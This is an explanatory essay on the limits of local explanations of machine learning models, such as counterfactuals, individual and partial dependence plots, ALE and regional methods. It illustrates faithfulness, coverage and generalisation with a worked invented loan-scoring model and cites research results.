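# Limits of local explanations of machine learning models: faithfulness, coverage and generalisation

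## What a local explanation is

A local explanation describes how a machine learning model behaves at one input, or in a region around it. For example, a bank that uses a model to decide on loans might tell a rejected applicant, "With £5,000 more in savings, you would have got the loan." This concerns only her application and does not describe the rest of the model's behaviour. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs, or over the whole population it serves.

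Researchers have built many methods for producing local explanations, and Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021) reviewed about two dozen in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. Two kinds are especially direct. A counterfactual explanation, like the bank's sentence, gives a changed input that receives a different decision. A feature-variation curve plots the model's output as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Both come straight from the model's outputs, so both can be exactly true of it. It is harder to establish how much anyone can conclude from them about the next applicant. This question also matters legally, because Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) doubt that local explanations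 in their current form could satisfy that right.

### The model as a function

For the purposes of explanation, a model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers describing one case, and returns a score f(x). Each number in the list is the value of a feature, such as income, age or blood pressure. To turn the score into a yes or no, whoever runs the model picks a threshold t and approves the case when f(x) ≥ t. Günther and colleagues, like most researchers who study explanations, take f as given and ignore the training that produced it.

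The running example is an invented loan model whose three features are income, savings and debts. All amounts are in thousands of pounds.

- If debts are at most 10, the score is income + 2 × savings.
- If debts exceed 10, the score is income + 0.5 × savings.
- If savings exceed income, subtract 60 from the score.
- The lender approves at a score of 50 or more.

Applicant A has an income of 30, savings of 5 and debts of 5, and so scores 30 + 2 × 5 = 40. Applicant B has the same income and savings but debts of 15, and scores 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5. The lender refuses both.

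The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision switches from one class to the other. Even in this small model it has several pieces. Among applicants with low debts and savings no larger than their income, it is the line income + 2 × savings = 50. Among those with debts above 10, it is the line income + 0.5 × savings = 50, which is much harder to reach by saving. Another piece lies at debts of 10, where some applicants lose the loan by owing slightly more. The 60-point penalty adds one more piece. With an income of 30 and low debts, savings of 30 give a score of 90, while savings of 31 give 32, a refusal.

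No sensible lender would write that penalty down, but the example includes it because models that learn from data can end up with such kinks without anyone intending them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, plot the decision boundary of a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. In their plot, an input can cross into the favourable class as one feature rises, then drop out again as it rises further. They grant that a bank might be unlikely to use such an odd function, but argue that the applicant can't take this for granted.

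We also need the input distribution P, which describes how often each combination of features occurs among real cases. The function f assigns a score to every possible applicant, including ones who will never apply, so we need P to know which applicants matter in practice. If two lenders use the same loan model, but most of the first lender's customers owe less than 10 and most of the second's owe more, then a statement about low-debt applicants covers most of the first lender's business and very little of the second's.

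### Models too complex to read

The loan model above doesn't need an explanation method because four lines of rules describe it completely. Models in actual use are rarely that simple. Carrillo and colleagues explain that in machine learning, people set the task and collect the data, but a learning algorithm, not a person, finds the decision rule that performs best. When there are many features, that rule can involve complex interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the values of several others.

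Even a small model can be too complex for a person to understand as a whole. In the *Scope of Interpretability* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar argues that any model with more than a handful of parameters probably won't fit in a person's short-term memory, and that nobody can really picture a linear model with five features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, similarly argues that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a linear model's prediction, a user can inspect every weight and still not understand the prediction. Neural networks are much harder to understand because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, and no one can follow them from input to output.

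One answer is to use only models that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with few terms. The usual objection is that these models are less accurate. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. It compared their AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid (a coin toss would get 0.5). A readable logistic regression reached 0.734 and a neural network reached 0.792. That gap is real but not very large, and the neural network also treated a disadvantaged group of applicants less equally than the regression did.

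Lenders are adopting complex models anyway. Affirm has started using a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to make credit decisions at US checkouts, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). Affirm's new model approves some people whom its older models declined, including people with no FICO score, the standard American credit rating.

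This creates a demand for post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training by applying a separate procedure to the finished model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) attributes the field's heavy focus on post-hoc methods to opaque models often outperforming readable ones. Many post-hoc methods are also model-agnostic, meaning they only need to feed inputs to the model and record its outputs, so the same method works on a random forest, a neural network or the four-line loan model.

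A local explanation can reveal a fault in a classifier even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out posts right. A local explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Because that explanation covered only a single post, the evidence that the fault was widespread came from counting words across the whole training set. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

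### Local and global

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats "post-hoc" and "local" as independent properties. "Post-hoc" refers to when the explanation arises, and "local" to how much of the model's behaviour it describes. The terms are easy to confuse because many popular methods are both. The loan model shows that a local explanation needn't be post-hoc, since we can explain A's refusal by reading the rules directly: A's debts are below 10, so the score is 30 + 10 = 40, which is 10 short.

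What makes an explanation local is the region over which it is supposed to hold. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) puts this precisely for explanations that take the form of a simple model T imitating the complex model f. Choose an input x*, a way of measuring the distance d between inputs, and a radius r. The inputs within that radius form a ball:

B_r(x*) = { x : d(x, x*) ≤ r }

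T is a local explanation of f at x* if T is simple and its error on the ball is low. T is a global explanation if it is simple and its error is low on the whole region where people intend to use f.

Within a straight-line distance of 5 from applicant A, measured in thousands of pounds, debts never exceed 10 and savings never exceed income, so the formula "income + 2 × savings" reproduces the model exactly. Applicant B is at a distance of 10, where the formula predicts a score of 40 but the true score is 32.5. The formula is therefore a perfect local explanation at radius 5 but not at radius 10. People who receive a sentence like the bank's usually aren't told the radius.

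Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation faithful to the whole model would also be faithful locally, but that finding one people can understand "remains a challenge for complex models". A locally faithful explanation may not hold for the whole model, because features that matter a great deal around one input may hardly matter overall. *Scope of Interpretability* gives a reason for optimism about local explanations. The price of a flat may depend on its size in a complicated way across the whole market, but within 10 square metres of a 100-square-metre flat, the relationship may well be close to a straight line.

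Many global methods handle complexity by averaging. *Methods Overview* says that they describe how features affect predictions on average. In the loan model, raising savings from 5 to 10 adds 10 points to A's score and 2.5 points to B's, so the average effect of 6.25 points is wrong for both. Splitting the applicants into groups helps, and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that global techniques also work on subgroups. A split at debts of 10 would work well here, but with a complex model, where to split is much of what we don't know. Still, *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes recent research as turning from single predictions to behaviour across the entire input space.

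### One true sentence, two applicants

Now suppose the lender tells applicant A, "With savings of 10, you would have been approved." A would then have scored 30 + 2 × 10 = 50, which is exactly enough for approval, so the statement is true without any approximation.

Applicant B has the same income and savings as A and hears about A's explanation. B might naturally start saving. With savings of 10, B would score 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35.

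| Applicant | Income | Savings | Debts | Score now | Score with savings of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 (refused) | 50 (approved) |
| B | 30 | 5 | 15 | 32.5 (refused) | 35 (refused) |

The sentence holds for A only because A's debts are low, but it doesn't mention debts, so B had no way to tell from it that larger debts would matter. It can also fail for an applicant whose debts are as low as A's. An applicant with A's savings and debts but an income of 29 would reach only 49 if their savings were changed to 10, and the lender would refuse again.

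Assuming that a local explanation also applies to similar cases is a common mistake. Günther and colleagues discuss a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whom a bank advises to raise the balance to $14,000. They argue that she might well assume the bank gives similar advice to people like her, such as those aged 30 to 35 who earn $45,000 to $55,000 and have little in the bank. She would be right if the model's decision boundary were smooth and regular, but she could be wrong if it were jagged, and her explanation would look the same in either case.

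A local explanation can be judged on three separate properties, though people tend to consider only one of them. Faithfulness is whether the explanation is true of the model. Coverage is the share of inputs, weighted by how often they occur, that it gives any information about. Generalisation is how well the conclusions that someone draws from it hold for other inputs.

The lender's sentence to A is perfectly faithful. Its coverage is close to nil because, taken strictly, it applies to only one combination of income, savings and debts. It generalises unevenly, since the conclusion "savings of 10 would be enough" holds for someone with an income of 31 and debts of 8 but fails for B. This pattern is typical of counterfactuals and feature-variation curves, at least for faithfulness. *Methods Overview* recommends both for justifying individual decisions because they faithfully reflect the model's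 raw predictions, whereas a method like LIME puts a second, simpler model on top of the first, and the simpler model can be wrong about it. Measuring faithfulness is complicated for such methods but takes only one line of arithmetic for the sentence to A.

"Generalisation" already has a meaning in machine learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as generalising well if the rules it found in its training data apply to the new situations of interest. This concerns how well the model fits the world, which for a lender means whether the people it approves repay. The generalisation of an explanation concerns how well a person's expectations match the model. Either can be good when the other is poor, so even if the loan model predicted repayment very well, B would still be wrong about what savings of 10 would do.

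An explanation can be faithful and have high coverage but still not be worth having. "Your score was below 50" is true of every applicant the lender refuses, present or future, but A learns nothing from it that wasn't in the refusal letter. Günther and colleagues raise this as a gap in the usual criteria, since a method that produced only trivialities could still count as faithful and stable. They therefore ask whether an explanation rules out any of the models that a person who knew only the decision would still have considered possible.

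## Plots that vary one feature at a time

The lender's sentence to applicant A describes the model at a single point, where A's savings are 10. A feature-variation curve shows A's score at every level of savings, with income and debts held fixed. Drawing the curve takes four steps.

1. Choose a case i and a feature j, such as applicant A and savings.
2. Choose a grid of values for that feature, for instance 20 values between the lowest and the highest in the data.
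3. For each grid value, copy the case, put the grid value in place of feature j and leave everything else alone.
4. Run the model on every copy and plot the scores against the grid values.

If v stands for a value of feature j, and r_i for all the other features of case i, the curve is

C_i(v) = f(v, r_i)

Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, call this a ceteris paribus curve, from the Latin for "other things equal". The other common name, individual conditional expectation (ICE), comes from *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), which drew one such curve for every case in a dataset, all in the same plot.

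### The savings curves of A and B

A earns 30 and owes 5, so A's score is 30 + 2S for savings S up to 30. Above 30, savings exceed income, so the 60-point penalty applies and the score becomes 2S − 30. The model therefore approves A with savings from 10 to 30, refuses A between 30 and 40, and approves A again from 40 upwards. B also earns 30 but owes 15, and scores 30 + 0.5S, which reaches only 45 at S = 30. Above that, the penalty applies to B too, so the model doesn't approve B until savings reach 160.

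| Savings | A's score | B's score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (now) | 40 | 32.5 | 36.25 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 16 | 62 | 38 | 50 |
| 30 | 90 | 45 | 67.5 |
| 31 | 32 | −14.5 | 8.75 |
| 40 | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| 64 | 98 | 2 | 50 |
| 160 | 290 | 50 | 170 |

Both curves are exact at these points, but a plot can mislead between them. Suppose an analyst plots A's curve at savings of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The scores are 30, 50, 70, 90, 50 and 70, and a line joining them never falls below 50 after the first approval. The plot misses the refusals between 30 and 40, although every plotted point is correct.

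### A thin slice of the model

Strictly, A's savings curve covers only applicants who earn exactly 30 and owe exactly 5. Plotting A's income and debts adds two more lines through the same point in feature space but leaves the rest of the space unexplored.

The number of untested combinations grows very fast with the number of features. For a model with 10 features and 20 values of each, one person's complete set of curves needs 10 × 20 = 200 queries. Plotting every pair of features needs 45 × 400 = 18,000, which is still easy. Trying every combination needs 20^10, or about 10^13, which would take nearly four months at a million queries a second. Many of those combinations will never occur among real applicants, so the raw count overstates the gap. But the 200 queries don't show what the model predicts for the combinations that do occur.

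The curves miss interactions between features. B's three curves make approval look hard to reach. If only one feature changes, B needs an income of 47.5 or savings of 160, and paying off all debts raises the score only to 40. But if B pays off 5 of debt and saves 5 more, B's debts fall to 10, each unit of savings adds 2 points instead of 0.5, and the score is 30 + 2 × 10 = 50. The model would approve B at this input, which none of B's curves passes through.

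Adding A's curves together doesn't show what happens when two features change at once. A's savings curve is at 80 when savings are 25, and A's debts curve drops by 7.5 points once debts pass 10. Combining them gives an expected score of 72.5 for an applicant with A's income, savings of 25 and debts of 15. The model's actual score for that applicant is 42.5, which means a refusal.

The sum would have been right if the model were additive in the feature, meaning that f(v, r) = g(v) + h(r). Everyone's curve would then have the same shape, shifted up or down, so one person's curve would show how changing the feature affects the output for everyone. However, a single curve is not enough to tell whether the model is additive in the feature.

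### Many curves and their average

Drawing the curves of many people is one way to find out. As Goldstein and colleagues point out, the curves run parallel if the feature doesn't interact with any other, and curves with different shapes are a sign of interaction. Differences in shape are hard to see when the curves start at different heights, so they also draw centred curves, which subtract each curve's value at some reference point v*:

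C_i(v) − C_i(v*)

With v* = 0, A's savings curve becomes 2S and B's becomes 0.5S. Both start at 0, and they reach 60 and 15 at savings of 30. A third version plots the slopes, here 2 and 0.5, to show where in the feature's range the cases start to differ.

Goldstein and colleagues tried this on a random forest that predicts median house prices in Boston census tracts. The average curve for the age of the houses was nearly flat, but the centred curves split in two directions. When the researchers coloured them by the number of rooms, predicted prices mostly rose with age in tracts with larger houses and fell in the others. The curves show that something interacts with age but not what, so the researchers had to guess that the number of rooms was worth colouring by. In large datasets, thousands of curves overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart. According to *SpICE* (2023), the software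 package h2o draws only ten curves however large the dataset is, which oversimplifies the results.

Many analysts plot only the average. Jerome Friedman introduced this partial dependence plot in 2001, before ICE plots existed. For n cases, its formula is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ_i f(v, r_i)

A partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value v for everyone, leaves their other features alone and averages the scores. According to *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021), the average is a useful summary if the individual curves follow a similar pattern. The savings curves of A and B follow different patterns. Their average crosses 50 at savings of 16, where A already scores 62 and B only 38. An adviser who relied on the average would tell A to save more than necessary and B to save an amount that leads to another refusal. After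 the penalty, the average returns to 50 at savings of 64, where A scores 98 and B scores 2.

Averaging can make an influential feature look irrelevant. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature when a second feature was positive, and fell just as steeply when it was negative. They fitted boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) to these cases. In the partial dependence plot, the first feature appeared to have no meaningful effect, but the ICE plot showed two groups of lines crossing in an X.

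The same researchers found a similar pattern in real patients. They modelled depression scores for 156 people in a clinical trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the predicted score. For individuals, switching treatment changed the prediction by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better scores with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones. To check that this wasn't noise, the researchers hid the plot among 19 others made from simulated data without any interaction, and the real one stood out. This is decent evidence that the interaction exists in the data, though a lineup of 20 plots can't give a significance level below 0.05.

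Outside a trial, a curve is weaker evidence about the world. A's savings curve shows what the model outputs for someone with more savings, but not whether saving makes anyone more likely to repay. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that the plots for their heart-disease model describe associations the model has learned, and that people shouldn't read them as causes.

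### Combinations that never occur

Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can produce an input unlike any real case. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Varying pregnancy across all patients creates inputs that describe pregnant men. The training data contain none, so the predictions for these inputs depend on how that type of model extrapolates.

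Hooker and Mentch generated two strongly correlated features, only the first of which affected the outcome, and trained models on 200 cases. The individual curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data, but could be very different elsewhere. The random forest made the irrelevant feature look influential, because each tree's prediction in an empty corner of the feature space comes from whichever data lie in line with that corner. The neural networks' predictions there varied a lot from one training run to the next. Linear models didn't have the problem, so it requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination Hooker and Mentch call very common.

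In *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026) study models that infer the gases in a distant planet's atmosphere from its spectrum, the amount of light at each wavelength. Neighbouring wavelengths are an extreme case of closely related features, and changing just one easily produces a spectrum that physics doesn't allow. The researchers therefore change neighbouring wavelengths together, in proportions that follow from the physics.

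Few fields can rely on physics. A more general remedy is to draw each curve only over values that are plausible given the person's other features. Hooker and Mentch use solid lines for the plausible range and dotted lines elsewhere, but they could work out that range only because they had generated the data themselves. With real data, estimating it requires another model. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average at each value then covers a different group of people, and the plot can attribute one feature's effect to another. The dispute continues. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call importance measures that shuffle features freely "flawed due to extrapolation errors" and propose several conditional alternatives.

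The best-known alternative for plots is accumulated local effects, or ALE, from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, which appeared in a journal in 2020 with Jingyu Zhu as co-author. ALE never moves a case far from its real value. It cuts the range of the feature into intervals with edges z_0, z_1, z_2 and so on. For each case in interval k, it computes how much the score changes between the two edges of that interval. It then averages these changes within each interval and adds the averages up from left to right:

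ALE(v) = Σ_{k ≤ k(v)} (1/n_k) × Σ_{i in interval k} [ f(z_k, r_i) − f(z_{k−1}, r_i) ]

Here n_k is the number of cases in interval k, and k(v) is the interval that contains v. A final step shifts the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero. For a smooth model and very narrow intervals, this becomes the integral of the average slope, taken at each point only over cases that really have that value:

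ALE(v) = ∫ from z_0 to v of E[ ∂f/∂x_j | x_j = z ] dz

Apley tested partial dependence and ALE plots on 200 cases whose two features had nearly equal values, with a decision tree as the model. Partial dependence was very inaccurate for small values of the first feature because it averaged in predictions from a region without data, where the tree's predictions were too high. The ALE curve stayed close to the true effect. When he retrained a neural network on 50 fresh datasets, ALE was close every time, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs only two queries per case, while partial dependence needs one per case for every grid value, which is 25 times as many with 50 values.

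ALE solves the extrapolation problem but not the averaging problem. If A and B are the only applicants with savings between 0 and 10, and their scores rise by 20 and 5 across that interval, the ALE curve rises by the average, 12.5. If everyone with savings between 10 and 20 owes little and earns more than 20, the curve rises by 20 in the second interval. It bends upwards at 10 because the two intervals contain different kinds of applicants, even though A's and B's own curves are both straight there. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) says that people interpret ALE plots in the same way as partial dependence plots, which is risky when features interact this strongly.

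Apley gives a mathematical example. Let f(x) = x_1 × x_2, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ. Every individual curve for x_1 is a straight line with slope x_2. Partial dependence is zero everywhere, and ALE is the parabola ρ(x_1² − 1). Apley calls the question of whether partial dependence or ALE is more meaningful here "largely academic", because nobody should interpret a single-feature effect alone when interactions are strong.

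Some researchers don't see the impossible combinations as a flaw, since the curve shows how the model does behave at those inputs. Goldstein and colleagues say that extrapolation should worry someone studying the curve to learn about the process behind the data, but that someone who will use the model for future predictions wants to know what it will output even where there were no data. They recommend marking each observation's actual value on the curve to show where the data lie. In a model of white wine quality, these marks showed that the predicted scores of low-alcohol wines began to rise in a range of acidity where the data contained no such wines.

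For an applicant, this second reason seems to me the right one to start from, so cutting curves off where the data end would be a mistake. Suppose almost nobody in the lender's data has savings above their income, and a cautious analyst therefore stops A's curve at 30. If A inherits money and applies with savings of 35, the lender will refuse, and A would have needed the missing part of the curve to foresee this. This defence works much less well for partial dependence than for individual curves. An average at savings of 35 mixes people for whom 35 is ordinary with people for whom it is nearly impossible, and no one can separate the two groups afterwards.

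### Splitting the population into regions

If one average conceals too much and a thousand curves are unreadable, we can average within groups of people whose curves look alike. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, find such groups with a decision tree. They first centre every curve on its own mean. For a group G, they then measure how far its curves lie from the group's average curve, summed over the grid:

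R(G) = Σ_v Σ_{i in G} [ C̃_i(v) − average of C̃ over G at v ]²

C̃_i is the centred curve of case i. The algorithm tries every possible split on every other feature, keeps the one that leaves the smallest total R in the two resulting groups, and repeats the process inside each group. For A and B on a grid of 0, 10, 20 and 30, R is 562.5, and a split at debts of 10 reduces it to zero. The split also identifies the feature responsible, which a plot of the curves alone doesn't.

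In a simulation with six features, the effect of one of them depended on two others. REPID split on those two, in the right order of strength, and the splits removed 97.5% of the variance among the curves. For a random forest that predicted survival among 891 Titanic passengers, the average curve for age fell until about 20 and then flattened. REPID split the passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. Women in the upper and middle classes had a high predicted chance of survival at any age, whereas for men in the middle and lower classes it dropped steeply between infancy and their twenties. These groups accounted for only 64% of the variation among the curves, so a passenger's own curve could still differ noticeably from the group's.

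REPID finds separate regions for each feature, which makes it hard to study several features together. Because it uses ICE curves, it also relies on impossible combinations of feature values. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces a successor, GADGET, which looks for regions that suit several features at once. GADGET also works with ALE and with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. The paper proves that enough splits on the right features remove all the variation due to interactions, but adds that people will rarely want to split that far, because so many regions are hard to interpret.

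In the loan model, low-debt applicants still have different curves after a split at debts of 10, because the 60-point penalty starts at savings of 30 for someone who earns 30 and at 45 for someone who earns 45. Each further split on income narrows the differences, but a few splits can't remove them.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a model with regional curves built in. CALM adds up one curve per feature, but which curve it uses for a feature can depend on the other features. When it predicts bicycle rentals, for example, it uses one curve for the hour of the day on working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another on days off, with a broad peak around midday. On 24 datasets, CALM was never less accurate than purely additive models with a single curve per feature, and it used only about eight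 extra curves.

CALM was usually less accurate than XGBoost, a kind of boosted trees, especially when predicting quantities. On the datasets with quantities to predict where XGBoost beat the additive model, CALM typically closed 17% of the gap when each curve could depend on one condition, 37% with two and 49% with three. Each extra condition roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader had to keep track of. This suggests that a small set of curves, even well-chosen ones, misses much of what makes a complex model accurate.

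The regions were fairly stable. When the researchers refitted CALM on five overlapping portions of each dataset, 71% of the features had the same structure all five times. They also asked 25 people how the predicted number of rentals would change when the hour changed. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM's curves, compared with 34% with the heatmaps that a rival type of model uses for pairs of features. The study was small and didn't vary the order of the two conditions.

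## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to one or more features that would lead to the decision the applicant wanted, whereas a feature-variation curve shows the result of a given change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argued that organisations should give such an explanation for every automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

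"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" addresses a legal problem. It argues that the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) contains no binding right to an explanation, and that companies resist disclosing their models because of trade secrets and because applicants might game the models. A counterfactual avoids the dispute over disclosure because nobody has to look inside the model to produce one.

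Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the outcome next time. The sentence about £45,000 could serve all three purposes. It shows that income made a difference. If the applicant really earns £48,000, she has found an error and can contest the refusal. If the bank's figure is right, she knows what income to aim for.

### How the search runs

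Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ by solving

min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far x′ lies from x. The squared term is zero when the model gives x′ the target score and grows as the score moves away from the target. The number λ sets how much weight this term gets. The search works like training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed, so it can use the same optimisation software.

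In practice, maximising over λ means solving for x′, raising λ, and solving again until the score is close enough to the target. Suppose applicant A (income 30, savings 5, debts 5, score 40) has a target of 50, and d is the squared straight-line distance. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for missing the target is small, and the best x′ adds only 0.67 to income and 1.33 to savings, for a score of 43.3. The score rises to 48.3 with λ = 1, 49.8 with λ = 10, and 49.98 with λ = 100. The solutions approach income +2 and savings +4, which gives a score of exactly 50.

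A lender that stopped at 49.98 would give A advice that leads to another refusal. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) avoids this by replacing the squared gap with a penalty that disappears once the score clears the threshold by a margin. This penalty also doesn't push the search beyond that margin, as a target of "as close to certain approval as possible" would.

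Most methods still search by gradient descent, as Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Training* (2026). These methods take small steps that improve the objective, so they can get stuck. Suppose d is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes in each feature, and the search for A starts at savings of 60. It moves down to savings of 40, where A's score is again 50, and stops because every small step from there either loses the approval or increases the distance. The result is true, but A would have to save 35 more when 5 more would be enough. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

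### What counts as close

The distance measure strongly affects which counterfactual is found. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them counted as small.

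Their remedy is to divide each change by how much the feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median value. With this distance, the same student needed an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter few features, which makes them easier to explain.

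Applicant A shows how much depends on this choice. Each of these changes takes A's score to exactly 50:

| Change for A | Straight-line distance | Manhattan distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings +5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Income +10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Income +2 and savings +4 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 6 | 2 |

All three explanations are true of the model, but they would give A different impressions. If A heard only about savings, A would probably conclude that the lender cares about a financial cushion. If A heard only about income, A would conclude that the job pays too little, and might give up. The joint change would suggest that both were only slightly too low. None of the three would lead A to suspect that debts matter.

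When each change is divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the closest counterfactual depends on the lender's customer data. If the MAD is 20 for income and 5 for savings, raising income by 10 is a distance of 0.5 and raising savings by 5 is a distance of 1, so the lender tells the applicant to earn more. If both MADs are 10, the distances are 1 and 0.5, and the lender tells the same applicant to save more, even though the model hasn't changed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to scaling by the data for this reason. They would rather measure distance by the money, effort or time a change would take, but they point out that this differs from person to person and that the lender rarely knows it.

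### Closest and weak counterfactuals

A closest counterfactual guarantees that every input nearer than it gets the original decision. In straight-line distance, A's closest counterfactual is the joint change, which is 4.47 away. Anyone within that distance of A has debts below 10 and savings below income, so their score is income + 2 × savings, and no shorter step can add the missing 10 points. The lender could therefore truthfully tell A that it would refuse every applicant less than 4.47 away. With Manhattan distance, the closest counterfactual is savings +5, and the guarantee covers a region of a different shape.

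A weak counterfactual is any input with a different decision. Savings of 40 and savings of 160 are both weak counterfactuals for A. Someone who hears "with savings of 40, you would have been approved" might reasonably assume that 20 isn't enough, although it is. Günther and colleagues separate the two kinds because the guarantee affects what people can infer about other cases.

Checking a weak counterfactual takes one query to the model, but checking that nothing closer exists is much harder. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that, for a model written as a formula over yes/no features, confirming that a counterfactual is the closest is co-NP-complete. No known method can do this quickly for every such model. Gradient searches don't check whether a closer counterfactual exists, so their results count only as weak counterfactuals until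 someone proves that none does, however small the change looks.

Several counterfactuals can also be equally close to the input. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) starts from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, for whom "if this had been so, that would have followed" is true when the "that" part holds in all the closest possible worlds where the "if" part is true. On this view, a full explanation lists every minimally distant input with a different decision. If distance is the number of features changed, A's list contains three alternatives: an income of at least 40, savings from 10 to 30, or savings of at least 40. The list is short only because the loan model is simple. Ignatiev and colleagues warn that such lists can be exponentially long or even infinite.

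### Plausible and possible changes

An input close to the original may not resemble any real case. Wachter and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, where changes that people can barely see often flip the decision. Researchers usually call these changes adversarial perturbations and treat them as attacks, but they meet the definition of a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues conclude that when a counterfactual serves as an explanation, coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close to the original input.

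Later methods therefore add requirements. To limit the number of changes, Mothilal and colleagues take a finished counterfactual and undo its small changes one at a time, for as long as the decision stays favourable. They also let users set limits, such as a maximum income, or name the features that can change. Altmeyer and colleagues call counterfactuals "plausible" if they look like real members of the desired class. A rejected applicant who follows such advice ends up with a profile like those of people who repaid. "Actionable" counterfactuals respect practical limits, such as the fact that a young applicant can't suddenly become older.

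In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) measured how often counterfactuals have no support in the training data. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case with the same decision, without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such training case. For each test case, they sampled points no farther away than the nearest correctly classified training case of the other class, and checked which of those assigned to the other class had such a path.

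Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, depending on the dataset and model. The highest figure came from a random forest trained on data about criminal reoffending. These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because a test case counts even if only one nearby counterfactual is unjustified. On average, 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified on the reoffending data, compared with 0.05% on a small dataset of iris flowers.

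Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on cases where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the results were still justified. The lowest rate was 63%, on the iris data, where very few cases can have met that condition. So although pockets of unjustified counterfactuals are common (logistic regression has none), these methods mostly returned results outside them.

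A counterfactual can pass this test and still be bad advice. Savings of 40 counts as justified for A if the training data include even one low-debt applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 who got a loan and repaid it. This is because, starting from the counterfactual, A's income can be raised to 40 and savings then lowered to 10 to match that applicant, without the model refusing the loan at any point.

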